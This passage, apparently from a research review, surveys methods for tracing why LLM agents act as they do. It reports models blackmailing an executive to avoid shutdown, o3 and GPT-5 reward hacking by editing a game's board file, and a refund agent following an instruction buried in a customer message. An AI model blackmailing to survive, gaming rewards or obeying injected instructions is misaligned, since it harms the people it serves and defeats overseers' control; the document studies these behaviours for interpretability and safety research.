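Here ‖y‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in y, so the score is how much smaller y would be without z. To explain a whole span of text, FlashTrace adds up the vectors in the span and scores contributions to the sum. This saves a great deal of work. An attention head sends the same content vector v_j from token j to every later position i, scaled by an attention weight α_ij, so

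Σ_i α_ij v_j = v_j × Σ_i α_ij

and the program has to compute v_j only once, however long the span is.

FlashTrace then makes a second hop to trace credit back through the reasoning. It weights the reasoning tokens by the credit they received in the first hop and computes which earlier tokens contributed to them. The final score for the input tokens is w₀ + ρw₁, where w₀ and w₁ are their scores from the first and second hops, and ρ is the share of credit that the first hop left on the reasoning. Further hops add terms of the same kind.

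FlashTrace takes under 20 seconds for a span of 5,000 tokens, while the fastest older method takes over 38 minutes. When the model has to follow a chain of variable assignments scattered through irrelevant text, FlashTrace ranks 51% to 76% of the relevant tokens in the top tenth, compared with 17% to 25% for the best alternative.

The evidence for the second hop is much weaker. Pan and colleagues also test their scores by masking the highest-ranked input tokens and measuring how quickly the model's text becomes improbable, where lower numbers are better. On a set of multi-step questions, the result is 0.127 without a second hop and 0.128 with one. This is no improvement, although the paper describes recursion as a significant one, so the method's advantage over older methods on that dataset must come from something other than the second hop. The main long-context tests also used only 1,024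 tokens, and no test involved an agent receiving tool results.

FlashTrace's scores also can't be negative, so they miss text that made an action less likely, like the verb "discuss" in the tool-calling study. *DeltaTrace* (2026) develops signed attribution for reasoning models. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) traces answers through reasoning text to parts of an image, which could help with agents that work from screenshots.

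*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) applies the recursive idea to agents' runs. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. Ordinary attribution points to the message just before, which confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance eligibility. The claim comes from an earlier message in which the agent judged the customer eligible. The agent based that judgment on the customer's health reason and an insurance field in a tool result, and it had found the booking through a user ID from the third message.

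Tokengeist finds such a chain by working backwards one message at a time. It uses a standard attribution method, such as averaging the attention weights, to pick up to three earlier messages that contributed most. If one of them came from the agent, Tokengeist traces that message in the same way. The search ends at a user message or system prompt. A tool result has no attention weights or other differentiable path leading back to the call that requested it, so Tokengeist adds a fixed link to that call, using the scaffold's record of which call produced which result, and continues from there.

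On τ-bench runs, recursion raises the share of original sources that the method finds from 18% to 87%, averaged over four models. Finding the right links is harder. The F1 score, which penalises both missed and invented links, rises from 20.6 to 55.0 out of 100 with Qwen2.5-7B and averaged attention.

It is less clear how much of this is interpretability. A recursive version that ignores attention and picks earlier messages by similarity of meaning still finds 76.5% of the sources. Its F1 score for links is only 14.7, so attention helps mainly with the steps in between. GPT-4.1 wrote the τ-bench transcripts, but the attention weights came from much smaller models that read them afterwards. The weights can therefore show where the information in a message came from, but they aren't evidence of what went on inside GPT-4.1. Tang and colleagues also repeated the test on transcripts that the smaller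 models wrote themselves, and recursion still helped. Language models produced the reference graphs and people checked a sample, so the scores measure agreement with an annotation, not with known causes.

*The Why Behind the Action* needs no activations or attention weights, only the probabilities that the model assigns to text. It reveals a run to the model piece by piece, where a piece is a message, a thought, a tool result or a retrieved memory. After each piece, it computes how probable the agent's final action a has become:

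gain of piece i = log p(a | pieces 1 to i) − log p(a | pieces 1 to i − 1)

A piece with a large gain is a candidate cause. The method scores the customer's message before the agent's decision appears, so it can identify the message as a candidate cause even when patching the third call would not.

The gains can also mislead in cases like the following. Suppose the log-probability of the refund command is −30 after the system prompt, −22 after the customer's message, −22 after the lookup command, −6 after the order record and −0.1 after the decision. The largest gain is 16, for the record, compared with 8 for the message. But the record's gain may come from the order number, which the command has to contain and the model could not have predicted. The customer's message would still be the reason for issuing a refund.

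Within the top-scoring pieces, the method ranks sentences by adding two quantities. One is how much the log-probability of the action drops when the sentence s is missing from the context C. The other is how the log-probability given the sentence alone compares with that given the full context. The full-context terms cancel, which leaves

score(s) = log p(a | s) − log p(a | C without s)

A sentence therefore ranks high if it nearly produces the action by itself and the rest of the context does not.

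The tests used nine runs of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, eight of them designed for the tests. In one run, a financial assistant told to be frugal recommends a $1,000 chair. The method traces this to a user's earlier report that an expensive laptop had paid for itself, and in particular to a sentence about earning back $800 from freelance work. This explanation is plausible, and useful to a developer who wants to know why the agent stopped being frugal.

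Five people marked the sentences they thought had contributed most, and the sentences all five chose served as the reference answers. The method's top sentence was among them 94.4% of the time, against 83.3% for deleting one sentence at a time. These figures fit 17 and 15 cases out of 18, a difference of two cases. The annotators judged which sentences looked like causes, but a model can act on something no reader would pick. The paper reports no numerical test of the first stage, which chooses the pieces and matters more in long runs.

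### Activations late in a run

Tools that compare calls also rely on the network working in roughly the same way throughout a run. Cui and Luo (2026) argue in *Do Agents Think Deeper?* that it uses its layers differently as a run goes on. They collected Minimax-M2 runs in research, coding and work with tables, and studied how that model and several others process them.

The main test is to skip one layer, so that its output is missing from the residual stream, and measure how much each later layer's contribution changes. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking on a coding run, skipping a layer in the first turn affects few later layers. By the fourth turn, it affects many more, including deeper ones. Predictions for later tokens also come to depend on middle and deep layers that hardly mattered at first. The same pattern appears in two separate subsets of the runs and when Minimax-M2 processes its own text.

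Cui and Luo also compare the direction of each layer's update with that of the residual stream it adds to. They interpret an update in the same direction as reinforcing what is already there, and one in the opposite direction as correcting it. In the first turn, the updates mostly reinforce. By the fifth turn, they switch back and forth between reinforcing and correcting, especially in the middle and deep layers.

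They attribute these changes to the growing complexity of the task, but later turns also have longer prompts, and the study doesn't control for length. This is a serious problem for the layer-skipping test, which measures the largest effect at any position in the text. If the transcript only grows, the fourth turn contains every position from the first turn plus thousands more, so the largest effect is almost certain to rise. They could easily have added a comparison with a long single document, or with a first turn that has irrelevant text in front of it.

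Another set of probes measures the layer at which the model's computation settles. In the Qwen models, the updates no longer oppose the residual stream from about layer 20 of 48 onward, but the logit lens doesn't come close to the final prediction until layers 44 to 47. In GLM-4.5-Air, the updates stop opposing the residual stream at layer 13 for research tasks and at layer 34 for coding and tables. These results are for whole domains, so they don't show whether depth changes during a run. They do suggest that the best layer to probe may depend on the kind of task.

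Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, raise a related problem with SAEs. An SAE's training objective adds up a separate penalty for each token. In statistical terms, this amounts to assuming that the features at different tokens are independent:

P(c₁, …, c_T) ∝ exp(−λ‖c₁‖₁) × … × exp(−λ‖c_T‖₁)

where c_t is the list of features at token t. It also amounts to assuming that about the same number of features is needed everywhere. Real activations fit neither assumption. Lubana and colleagues find that the number of dimensions needed to describe them grows steadily with position in the text, and that the preceding 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variance in the current vector. If an SAE allows too few features for what the vector contains, it can describe two nearly identical vectors with different features. The SAE in the web-agent study allowed 64 features at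 every token, whether the token came at the start of the task or after nine actions.

Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation vector into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a part that is new at the current token. A learned attention mechanism predicts the first part, and a sparse set of features describes the second. They report that the predictable part follows events in a story and separates the user's turns from the assistant's, and that people can label the features in the new part much as they label those of an ordinary SAE.

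For an agent, the predictable part might contain the goal and the current plan, while the new part might contain the content of the latest tool result. If so, a sudden change in the predictable part after the customer's message could show when the refund agent took on a stranger's goal. The paper's examples are sentences, stories and dialogues, so nobody yet knows whether the split works this way when most of the text is code, web pages and database records.

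## Do the reasons an agent writes down cause what it does?

The tools in the last section follow information through activations, but much of what passes from one step of a run to the next is text that the agent wrote. In the refund run, the second call ends with a decision in plain English, probably with a reason attached. The developer can read the reason, but needs an experiment to find out whether the agent would have refunded the money without it. Experiments so far suggest that a model's written plans often change what it does, while its stated motives may have very little effect on it.

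### From activations to sentences

Macar and colleagues study sentences instead of single forward passes because a long piece of reasoning is spread over thousands of passes, and the random choice of a token after each one blocks gradients. Bogdan and Macar note in a blog post on their research that there are 10 to 30 times fewer sentences than tokens. A sentence also often makes a single claim, which a researcher can remove or replace.

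Because sampling is random, a recorded piece of reasoning is one of many the agent could have written. A sentence in it matters to the extent that it changes the probability of each outcome.

### Resampling

To estimate those odds, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, repeatedly cut a model's reasoning short and let the model finish it again. For a sentence S_i, the procedure is:

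1. Keep the reasoning up to and including S_i, let the same model write 100 continuations, and count the final answers.
2. Cut the reasoning just before S_i and generate another 100 continuations. In each one, the model writes a new sentence T_i in place of S_i and carries on from there.
3. Compare the two distributions of answers.

Both sets of continuations share the text before S_i, so that text can't explain the difference between them. The continuations from just before one sentence also serve as the continuations from just after the previous one, which halves the number needed.

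The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is zero if they are the same:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ_a P(a) log [P(a) / Q(a)]

If A_i is the final answer with S_i in place and A′_i the answer after resampling, the importance of the sentence is D[p(A′_i) ‖ p(A_i)]. This understates the effect if the new sentence often means the same as the old one. Bogdan and colleagues therefore keep only the continuations in which it doesn't, and call the result counterfactual importance:

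importance(S_i) = D[p(A′_i | T_i ≉ S_i) ‖ p(A_i)]

The symbol ≉ means that an embedding model, which turns sentences into vectors, rates the two as less similar than the median pair in the data.

They applied this to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten hard mathematics questions, with one correct and one incorrect solution for each. One question is how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model starts by multiplying five digits by four bits, which gives 20. This is wrong, because the first digit needs only three bits. In sentence 13 it proposes converting the number to decimal instead, and from there it usually reaches the right answer, 19. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, doesn't detect the importance of sentence 13, because the model hasn't done the conversion at that point.

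Across the 20 solutions, sentences that plan or express doubt had higher counterfactual importance than sentences that calculate. That makes sense, because once the plan is to convert the number, most of the arithmetic follows.

### When a deleted idea comes back

Models often return to an idea after a researcher removes the sentence that expresses it. Macar and colleagues measure this with a resilience score. They resample the text from that sentence onward and find the new sentence closest in meaning to the original. If the match is close enough, they cut the text at the matching sentence and resample from there. The score is the number of times the idea returns before the new text contains no close match.

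They also define a stricter measure, counterfactual++ importance, which uses only the continuations in which the idea never comes back:

importance++(S_i) = D[p(A′_i | T_j ≉ S_i for all j ≥ i) ‖ p(A_i)]

Suppose the refund agent writes "The message says the usual refund rules don't apply here" and pays the refund in 90 of 100 continuations after that sentence. The table, which uses natural logarithms, shows invented results for 100 continuations that start just before the sentence.

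| Continuations counted | Refunds | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70 of 100 | 0.15 |
| Those whose new sentence means something else | 25 of 50 | 0.51 |
| Those in which the idea never comes back | 4 of 20 | 1.36 |

The last row is harder to interpret than the second. Selecting continuations by the meaning of the replacement sentence is harmless, because that sentence is drawn at random from a fixed starting point. But whether the idea returns later depends on how the reasoning goes. If the agent decides against a refund for some other reason, such as the age of the order, it has no need to mention the rules again, and the filter will tend to keep that continuation. Some of the drop from 50% to 20% may therefore reflect which continuations the filter keeps rather than the loss of the idea.

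### Do models blackmail to survive?

Macar and colleagues applied these measures to a scenario from Anthropic researchers. A model plays Alex, an AI assistant with access to a company's email. It is 4:53 pm, and the emails show that an executive named Kyle plans to wipe Alex at 5 pm and is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose the affair unless Kyle cancels the wipe. Their reasoning often contains sentences like "My primary goal is survival", which seem to state the motive for the threat.

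For each of four open-weight models, the study took 20 pieces of reasoning that led to blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Another model sorted the responses into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

Statements about self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was between about 0.001 and 0.003. With two equally likely outcomes, that would be a shift of two to four percentage points, which is less than the difference chance typically produces between two sets of 100 continuations. Adding self-preservation sentences to the reasoning also had almost no effect. Planning sentences, such as one proposing an email to Kyle about the affair, had much higher importance on this stricter measure, but the ordinary measure showed no clear difference between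 the categories.

The filter could explain part of the high score for plans. A model that blackmails Kyle will nearly always have written a plan to do so, which means that continuations without such a plan mostly contain no blackmail. But the same bias would, if anything, make sentences about self-preservation look more important than they are, so the result for them is fairly convincing.

However, this result concerns only stated motives, and a model may act on a motive it doesn't state. The prompt still contains the announcement of the wipe and an instruction to consider what the model's situation means for its ability to pursue its goals. One of the study's example plans is to threaten Kyle "unless he cancels the wipe", which already includes the aim of preventing the shutdown. Deleting "My primary goal is survival" leaves all of this in place. Macar and colleagues describe the statements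 as more like rationalisations after the fact than causes, but they call this a null finding and don't claim to have settled whether self-preservation occurs in current models.

The scenario is also a very short agent run. All the emails are in the prompt, and the model writes its reasoning and its own emails in one response, without receiving any tool results.

### Hand-written edits

Researchers had previously tested the influence of a model's reasoning by inserting a sentence they had written themselves. If the model carried on as before, they could conclude that the reasoning didn't matter much. Macar and colleagues suspected that models ignore such sentences because they don't fit the surrounding reasoning.

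They inserted sentences that might deter blackmail, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. Some were handwritten, and others came from another model or from a different piece of reasoning by the same model. All of these are off-policy, meaning the model would be unlikely to write them at that point. For the on-policy version, they sampled many next sentences from the model itself and picked those with the intended meaning.

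Off-policy sentences mostly changed the blackmail rate very little, while on-policy sentences had larger effects and, for some targets, reduced the rate to zero. Results were similar in a second scenario, about whistleblowing.

The difference is smaller in the text right after the insertion. In the blackmail scenario, on-policy sentences changed the model's plan 67.4% of the time, compared with 62.0% to 64.7% for the off-policy kinds. The model ignored 11.4% of the on-policy sentences and about a quarter of the off-policy ones.

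The source of the sentence may not explain the difference in outcomes, because hand-written insertions also tend to be vaguer. A typical one is "Actually, I'm not sure about this", whereas one of the model's own sentences, "However, that's speculative", responds to a specific idea about using Kyle's passcode. A person who wrote equally specific objections might do better. Macar and colleagues partly tested this by having an AI agent write sentences while seeing how probable they were under the model, and these still worked less well than resampled ones.

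In mathematics the pattern reversed. The model ignored 32.3% of resampled sentences but only 9.2% of hand-written ones, perhaps because a correction to a calculation makes sense wherever it appears. So a hand-written edit with no effect is weak evidence that the reasoning is irrelevant, at least when a model is deciding what to do. A developer who pastes "Check whether this customer is entitled to a refund" into the agent's reasoning and sees no change could learn more by trying a sentence the agent might have written.

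### Hints that the reasoning never mentions

A model's reasoning can also leave out something that influenced it. Macar and colleagues gave the same 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the chance of that answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each of these questions, they picked one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

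They then moved the first i sentences of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint, let the model finish 100 times, and measured

h(i) = p(hinted answer | question without hint, S_1, …, S_i)

This resembles activation patching, but it moves text between the two versions instead of activations. It also measures how much of the hint's effect passes through the model's own words, which patching a recorded transcript does not test.

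The probability of the hinted answer usually rose gradually as the researchers moved more sentences, with no single sentence responsible for most of the increase. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. They think the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, and no particular sentence has to be a lie. Across all the reasoning they collected, "Wait", which often signals a second thought, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

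The rising curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose reasoning that ended at the hinted answer. Revealing more of any argument that ends at B will probably make B more likely, with or without a hint. A good control would be reasoning that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. The drop in "Wait" doesn't have this problem, since it comes from the whole collection.

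Clearing or compaction can put an agent in the same situation, if it removes the buried instruction but keeps reasoning that the instruction influenced.

In a third experiment, Qwen3-8B read CVs for an IT position, with names suggesting different genders and ethnicities, and decided whom to interview. Its reasoning almost never mentioned gender or ethnicity. Macar and colleagues generated 500 pieces of reasoning for each combination of CV and name, resampled once from each sentence, and grouped similar sentences to estimate their average effects on the decision. Sentences that appeared more often for a Black woman than for a white man tended to favour an interview, though the correlation was weak (0.25). In a separate regression, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect, and the result was significant for five of the eight CVs.

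The same data show why looking for sentences that correlate with an outcome isn't enough to find its causes. "Therefore, the answer is no" precedes a rejection 99% of the time but has almost no causal effect, because the decision has already been made by then. "He's bilingual in English and Spanish" lowered one candidate's chance of an interview by 5.9 percentage points, though few readers would have picked that sentence out of the transcript.

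### From sentences to actions

Providers of closed models don't give the access needed to cut a model's reasoning in the middle. In *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking in Closed Frontier Models* (2026), Gerson and Aditya tried resampling whole actions instead, which requires only API access. They define an action as a tool call with its result, or a reply to the user, along with any reasoning before it.

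Their agents had a command line and played tic-tac-toe on a 6×6 board against a program they were almost certain to lose to. (They also played chess.) An agent gained 10 points for a win and lost one for a draw or loss. It could buy a hint for its next move at a set price. It could also cheat, for instance by editing the file that stored the board. Getting a high score by exploiting a flaw like this instead of doing the task is called reward hacking. Before the official game, each agent read the game's code and lost a practice game, so that differences in cheating wouldn't merely reflect which agents had found the flaw or realised how strong the opponent was.

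The main measure is the hint-hack ratio, the number of runs with a hint divided by the number with either a hint or a hack. As the points deducted for a hint increased, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro all bought fewer hints relative to how often they cheated. When the deduction was 11 points, which left the agent at −1 even if it won, they almost never bought one. Gemini 3 Pro was the most inclined to cheat and GPT-5 the least. Three weaker models kept buying hints at 11 points, which suggests that they weren't really weighing the deduction.

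This establishes that price affects the models' choices, but not what they trade off against it. Gerson and Aditya point out that an agent that only maximized points would always cheat and never buy a hint.

To find which actions mattered, they adapted the resampling measure. With x for the prompt, A_0 to A_i for the actions so far and m for the outcome measure,

importance(A_i) = E[m | x, A_0, …, A_i] − E[m | x, A_0, …, A_{i−1}]

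Unlike the KL divergence, this difference has a sign, so it shows whether an action made cheating more or less likely.

They resampled four of o3's runs, generating 20 continuations from before and after each action. In the two runs that ended in cheating, the most important action was an early attempt to read the opponent's code. The attempt failed with an error and taught the agent nothing useful, but the agent still became more likely to cheat. In the two runs that ended with a hint, o3 went straight to the practice game, and in one of these the ratio rose from about 0.5 to about 0.8 over a few actions.

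With 20 continuations on each side, a change from 0.5 to 0.8 is only about two standard errors, and the largest of many noisy estimates tends to be large partly by chance. But the four runs agree, and attempts to read the code were also associated with cheating across the wider set of runs. Gerson and Aditya call the evidence moderate, which seems fair.

It's less clear why the action mattered. According to the provider's summary, o3's reasoning just before it tried to read the code included the aim of ideally avoiding hints to maximise its score. That thought may have led to both the attempt and the later cheating. The hidden reasoning remains available to o3 through later tool calls, so holding the action fixed also holds the thought fixed.

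The method found no clear pattern for GPT-5. In one run, the decisive action was to import the hint program directly and so avoid the charge. GPT-5 did this in none of 20 new attempts from the same point, which is consistent with a true rate between nearly zero and about 14%. The action is also the hack itself, so its high importance explains little more than pointing at the refund command does. In another run, none of the 20 continuations from one point ended in a hint or a hack, so the ratio was undefined.

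Gerson and Aditya also looked at whether moral reservations kept GPT-5 from cheating. They generated 200 continuations from one fixed point after a lost practice game, and 43 ended in cheating. GPT-5 often remarked that a trick felt like cheating and sometimes used it anyway. Continuations with such remarks had a somewhat lower hint-hack ratio, meaning relatively more cheating, possibly because an agent has to think of a trick before it can object to it. The difference nearly vanished among continuations in which GPT-5 considered a trick. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

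Another experiment had a similar result to the one on hand-written edits. Both o3 and GPT-5 cheated more after losing a practice game than after winning one against a weak opponent. When they only read the result in the prompt, the effect mostly disappeared for o3 and was weaker for GPT-5. An agent that played the game also has the moves in its context, so the two conditions differ in information as well as in who wrote the text. Still, a developer who wants to know how an agent reacts to a failed refund should probably let a refund fail rather than add a line saying that one did.

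Gerson and Aditya call this work preliminary. It was a two-week project in a research training programme. They make no claims about what the models were thinking and don't plan to do further work on these environments.

### What it costs, and what stays hidden

The solutions in the mathematics study averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Generating 100 continuations from every sentence takes roughly 30 million tokens for one solution, if each continuation is about as long as the text it replaces, so Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring. Resampling only at a few promising points, or once per sentence across many runs as in the CV study, takes fewer tokens. The reward-hacking project cost about $3,000, nearly all of it for API calls. With agents, every continuation also has to run its tools again, which is a problem when those tools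 take real actions such as issuing refunds.

Resampling a single run can also lead researchers to mistake an accident for a pattern, as the GPT-5 results show. *Global CoT Analysis* instead groups similar steps from 1,000 pieces of reasoning on the same prompt. The resulting map helped predict how often a half-finished piece of reasoning would lead to the right answer, about as well as Gemini 3 Pro did after seeing 20 examples. Neither did very well compared with always guessing 50%.

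Closed models are harder to study because outsiders see only a summary of the reasoning. The model didn't write the summary, so outsiders can't cut it off at a sentence and have the model continue from there. Only the provider can run these sentence-level experiments. The summary may also leave out or distort the thought that mattered. Gerson and Aditya still think summaries are detailed enough to suggest hypotheses, which researchers could then test by changing the environment. These experiments alone can't establish whether written reasoning is reliable enough for monitoring.

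Even with full access, resampling treats the model as a black box. It can show that sentence 13 turned a wrong answer into a right one, but not what in the network made the model propose a conversion to decimal, or how later passes used the proposal. Bogdan and colleagues took a step toward explaining this by blocking all attention to one sentence and measuring how the predictions for each later sentence changed. The results agreed only modestly with resampling, with an average correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, because blocking attention measures only direct effects, while resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences in between. Blocking attention also puts the network in a state that did not occur in training.

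The methods work best in sequence. Resampling can first narrow thousands of forward passes down to the few dozen that produced one important sentence, and probes, patching and attribution graphs can then be used to analyze those passes.

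## Which step of a run caused the outcome?

The tic-tac-toe experiments resampled whole actions instead of sentences. A developer can do the same with the refund run, and can also change the tool results and prompts between the agent's actions, to find which step is to blame and so needs fixing. Reading the transcript takes the least work, and rerunning the agent from each step is more reliable, but the step identified depends on which of several reasonable methods is used to score the reruns.

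### A run as a causal model

A structural causal model is a list of variables with a rule for each, which computes it from earlier variables and some random noise of its own. An agent's run fits this form with one change to the loop from the first section. Instead of writing that the model draws the action a_t from π(· | h_t), we write

a_t = g(h_t, u_t)

where u_t stands for the random numbers that the sampling software used at step t. With the same history and the same random numbers, the model writes the same action. The tools, the scaffold and the developer's scoring rule supply the rules for everything else, including the outcome y.

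In such a model, intervening on a variable X, written do(X := x), means replacing its rule with the value x and leaving every other rule alone. Everything before X stays the same, and the model recomputes everything after it. This differs from comparing runs in which the agent happened to act differently. For example, runs in which the agent checks the refund policy might end in refunds more often only because the agent checks the policy when customers are insistent, and insistent customers get more refunds.

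Shah defines five interventions for *Causal Agent Replay*, an open-source tool that carries them out:

- Redraw an action, by letting the same model choose again from the same history.
- Force an action, for example by making the second call end in a refusal.
- Replace a tool result, for example with an order record from three years ago.
- Edit the history, for example by deleting the buried instruction.
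- Swap the model from some step onward.

Running the agent forward many times after any of these changes gives a distribution of outcomes. Shah bases attribution on redrawing, because it changes only the random sampling of one decision and doesn't require anyone to invent an alternative action. A forced action may be one the agent would never take, just as a hand-written sentence inserted into a model's reasoning may be one the model would never write.

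### Redrawing one step redraws the rest

Shah's tool scores step k by keeping the earlier actions as recorded, sampling action k again, running the agent from there, and comparing the share of bad outcomes with the recorded run. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that when the message contains the buried instruction, the agent decides on a refund 90% of the time and carries out 99% of those decisions. Suppose also that it never issues a refund without first deciding to.

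| Step redrawn | New runs that end in a refund | Change from the recorded run |
|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | 89% | −11 points |
| Decision | 89% | −11 points |
| Refund command | 99% | −1 point |
| Confirmation | 100% | 0 |

The lookup appears to matter exactly as much as the decision, although almost any support agent would have looked up the order. This is because when a run is restarted at the lookup, the agent also makes the decision again, so the decision's effect shows up in both rows. We therefore can't tell which step caused the outcome from the size of the effects.

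Shah's solution, a point-of-commitment rule, selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. This is the last step at which deciding again might still have saved the run. With 100 new runs per step, the rule would usually correctly select the decision here.

One weakness of the rule is that its answer can depend on how many new runs the developer does. The refund command has a small but real effect of one point. With 1,000 new runs per step, the interval for that effect would normally exclude zero, and the rule would then select the command, even though Shah calls blaming that step a category error. A minimum effect size would prevent this, but someone has to choose it.

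Taking the difference between neighbouring rows of the table works better. The chance of a refund rises from 89% to 99% once the agent has made its recorded decision, so the decision contributes 10 percentage points. The chance is 89% both before and after the lookup, so the lookup contributes nothing. The command contributes one point. Gerson and Aditya scored actions this way in their reward-hacking experiments. This method uses the same new runs as Shah's and needs no rule for choosing among the steps.

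All of these numbers shrink as the agent does the wrong thing more reliably. If the buried instruction worked every time, redrawing any step would change nothing, and Shah's rule would have no step to select. Redrawing can only find causes in the randomness of the agent's own choices. The developer has to edit the history to find a cause in the input. In the earlier example, deleting the instruction cuts the refund rate from 89% to 5%, a far larger effect than redrawing any step has.

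### Steps that fail only together

Some failures need two mistakes. For example, an agent might refund an expired order only if it misreads the date and also skips the policy check. Resampling either step could prevent the refund, so each step looks almost fully responsible, and their separate effects add up to more than the total effect.

For such cases Shah uses the Shapley value, whose formula appeared with the SHAP example, with the steps of the run as the contributors. Here v(S) is the probability of a bad outcome when the steps in a set S keep their recorded actions and the agent samples new actions for the others.

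Shah tested this on an artificial three-step run that ends badly only if two particular steps both go wrong. The exact total to share out is 0.91, which fits a 30% chance of each step going wrong when redrawn (1 − 0.3² = 0.91). The probability of a bad outcome is then 0.09 with neither step fixed, 0.30 with one fixed and 1 with both fixed. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each step

φ = ½ [(0.30 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.30)] = 0.455

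Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for the remaining one. Redrawing single steps would give 0.91 for the earlier of the two, because redrawing it also redraws the later one, and 0.70 for the later one. These sum to 1.61, well over the total of 0.91. The point-of-commitment rule would select only the later step.

The number of sets to test doubles with every step, so a 20-step run has over a million. The program therefore samples random orders of the steps, up to a budget. It also estimates v(S) again whenever a set recurs. Reusing the old estimate would take less computation but would make the confidence intervals misleadingly narrow.

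Shapley values make sense when a failure takes two separate decisions, but not when one step merely carries out another. In the refund run, they give 0.05 to the decision and 0.06 to the command. The command gets slightly more because keeping it fixed guarantees a refund, even in runs where the redrawn decision is to refuse. An agent very rarely writes "no refund" and then issues one, but the formula gives that case the same weight as any other. In runs like this, Shapley values bring back the error that Shah set out to avoid.

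### Searching for a repair

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) looks for a correction to a single step that turns a failed run into a success. For each step, a language model proposes three small corrections after seeing the earlier steps, the error messages and the right answer. The step counts as responsible if at least one of the three would have led to success. If several work, the method keeps the smallest, which developers can also use as training data.

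On sets of school mathematics, Python programming, web-search and medical-browsing tasks, the method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 43%. The rate ranged from 22% for web search to 52% for mathematics. (The counts for programming are inconsistent, with 523 successes and 488 failures in 947 tasks.)

The researchers executed the corrected runs only for programming tasks. For the other three kinds of task, a language model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed, which is weaker evidence that the repairs work. Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 repairs by hand for each kind of browsing task. Excluding unclear cases, they confirmed 91% for web search and 86% for medical browsing.

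Seeing the right answer also helped the model propose corrections that worked, even though the prompt forbade using the answer directly. Without it, the share that worked fell from 63% to 41% for web search and from 65% to 59% for medical browsing, but didn't fall for mathematics or programming. This matters for attribution because a model that knows the answer can often insert it into a step that had no error.

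With any method of this kind, luck can also make a correction look effective if the agent resamples its later steps afterward. If an agent would succeed 30% of the time by simply retrying from some point, three useless corrections at that point would produce at least one success 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). A good control would be to rerun the agent three times from the same point with the step unchanged.

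A repair can also work at a step other than the one where the mistake was made. In the refund run, one could repair the decision by writing a refusal, the command by replacing it with a polite reply, or even the lookup by adding a remark that the customer's message contains a suspicious instruction. Testing repairs can show a developer where a fix could go, even when the buried instruction succeeds every time and redrawing finds nothing. But it's weak evidence of which step caused the failure.

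### How well does reading the transcript work?

Rerunning an agent is expensive, so most developers would rather give the transcript to a language model and ask where the run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard test of this approach, a set of 184 failed runs called Who&When. Some of the runs come from teams of agents that an algorithm assembled for each task, and the rest come from a hand-built multi-agent system.

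The right answer for each run is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent 84 hours choosing these steps by reading the logs and sometimes visiting the websites that the agents had used. The labels therefore rest on the experts' judgement of what would have happened if a mistake had been corrected. Each expert was initially unsure about 15% to 30% of the choices.

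The best method in that paper identified 14.2% of the steps. Shah and many others quote this figure. It matches the average of four results for GPT-4o, which read the log one step at a time, with and without the task's correct answer, on both kinds of run. Picking a step at random would average about 11.6% across the same four settings. Naming the responsible agent was much easier, with 53.5% accuracy.

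Language models have since become considerably better at this. In October 2026, Zheng, Wu and colleagues published results for several current models in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*.

| Judge | Algorithm-generated runs | Hand-built system |
|---|---|---|
| Random step | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, told the correct answer | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4o, not told | 15.3% | 8.8% |
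| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |

The 14% figure is therefore out of date, but the best models still miss about half of the steps or more. The newer percentages are consistent with samples of only 63 and 28 runs, in which case the gap between 25.0% and 39.3% would be four runs. The labels have been public since 2025, so the newer models' training data may include some of them.

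Zheng and colleagues also examined the activations of seven small open-weight models as they processed the transcripts. A linear probe on the last token of each step identified the labelled step more often than any prompt did, in every model and on both kinds of run. For Qwen2.5-7B on the algorithm-generated runs, the probe scored 47.6%, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. They conclude that the models encode the answer but do not output it.

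The probe has an advantage in this comparison because it learned from labelled runs and the prompted model did not. A probe can learn patterns in the labels, such as where in a run the experts tended to place the mistake, so a classifier that sees only the position of each step would be a useful baseline. Better evidence comes from an intervention called grafting. It takes a vote among attention heads that tend to attend most to the faulty step, then pushes the heads that write the model's answer towards the winning step. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 14.3% to 30.2%. Grafting still needs labelled runs to choose the heads, but the answer comes from the model's own output. None of these results show what happened inside the network that made the mistake, because the models only read other agents' transcripts.

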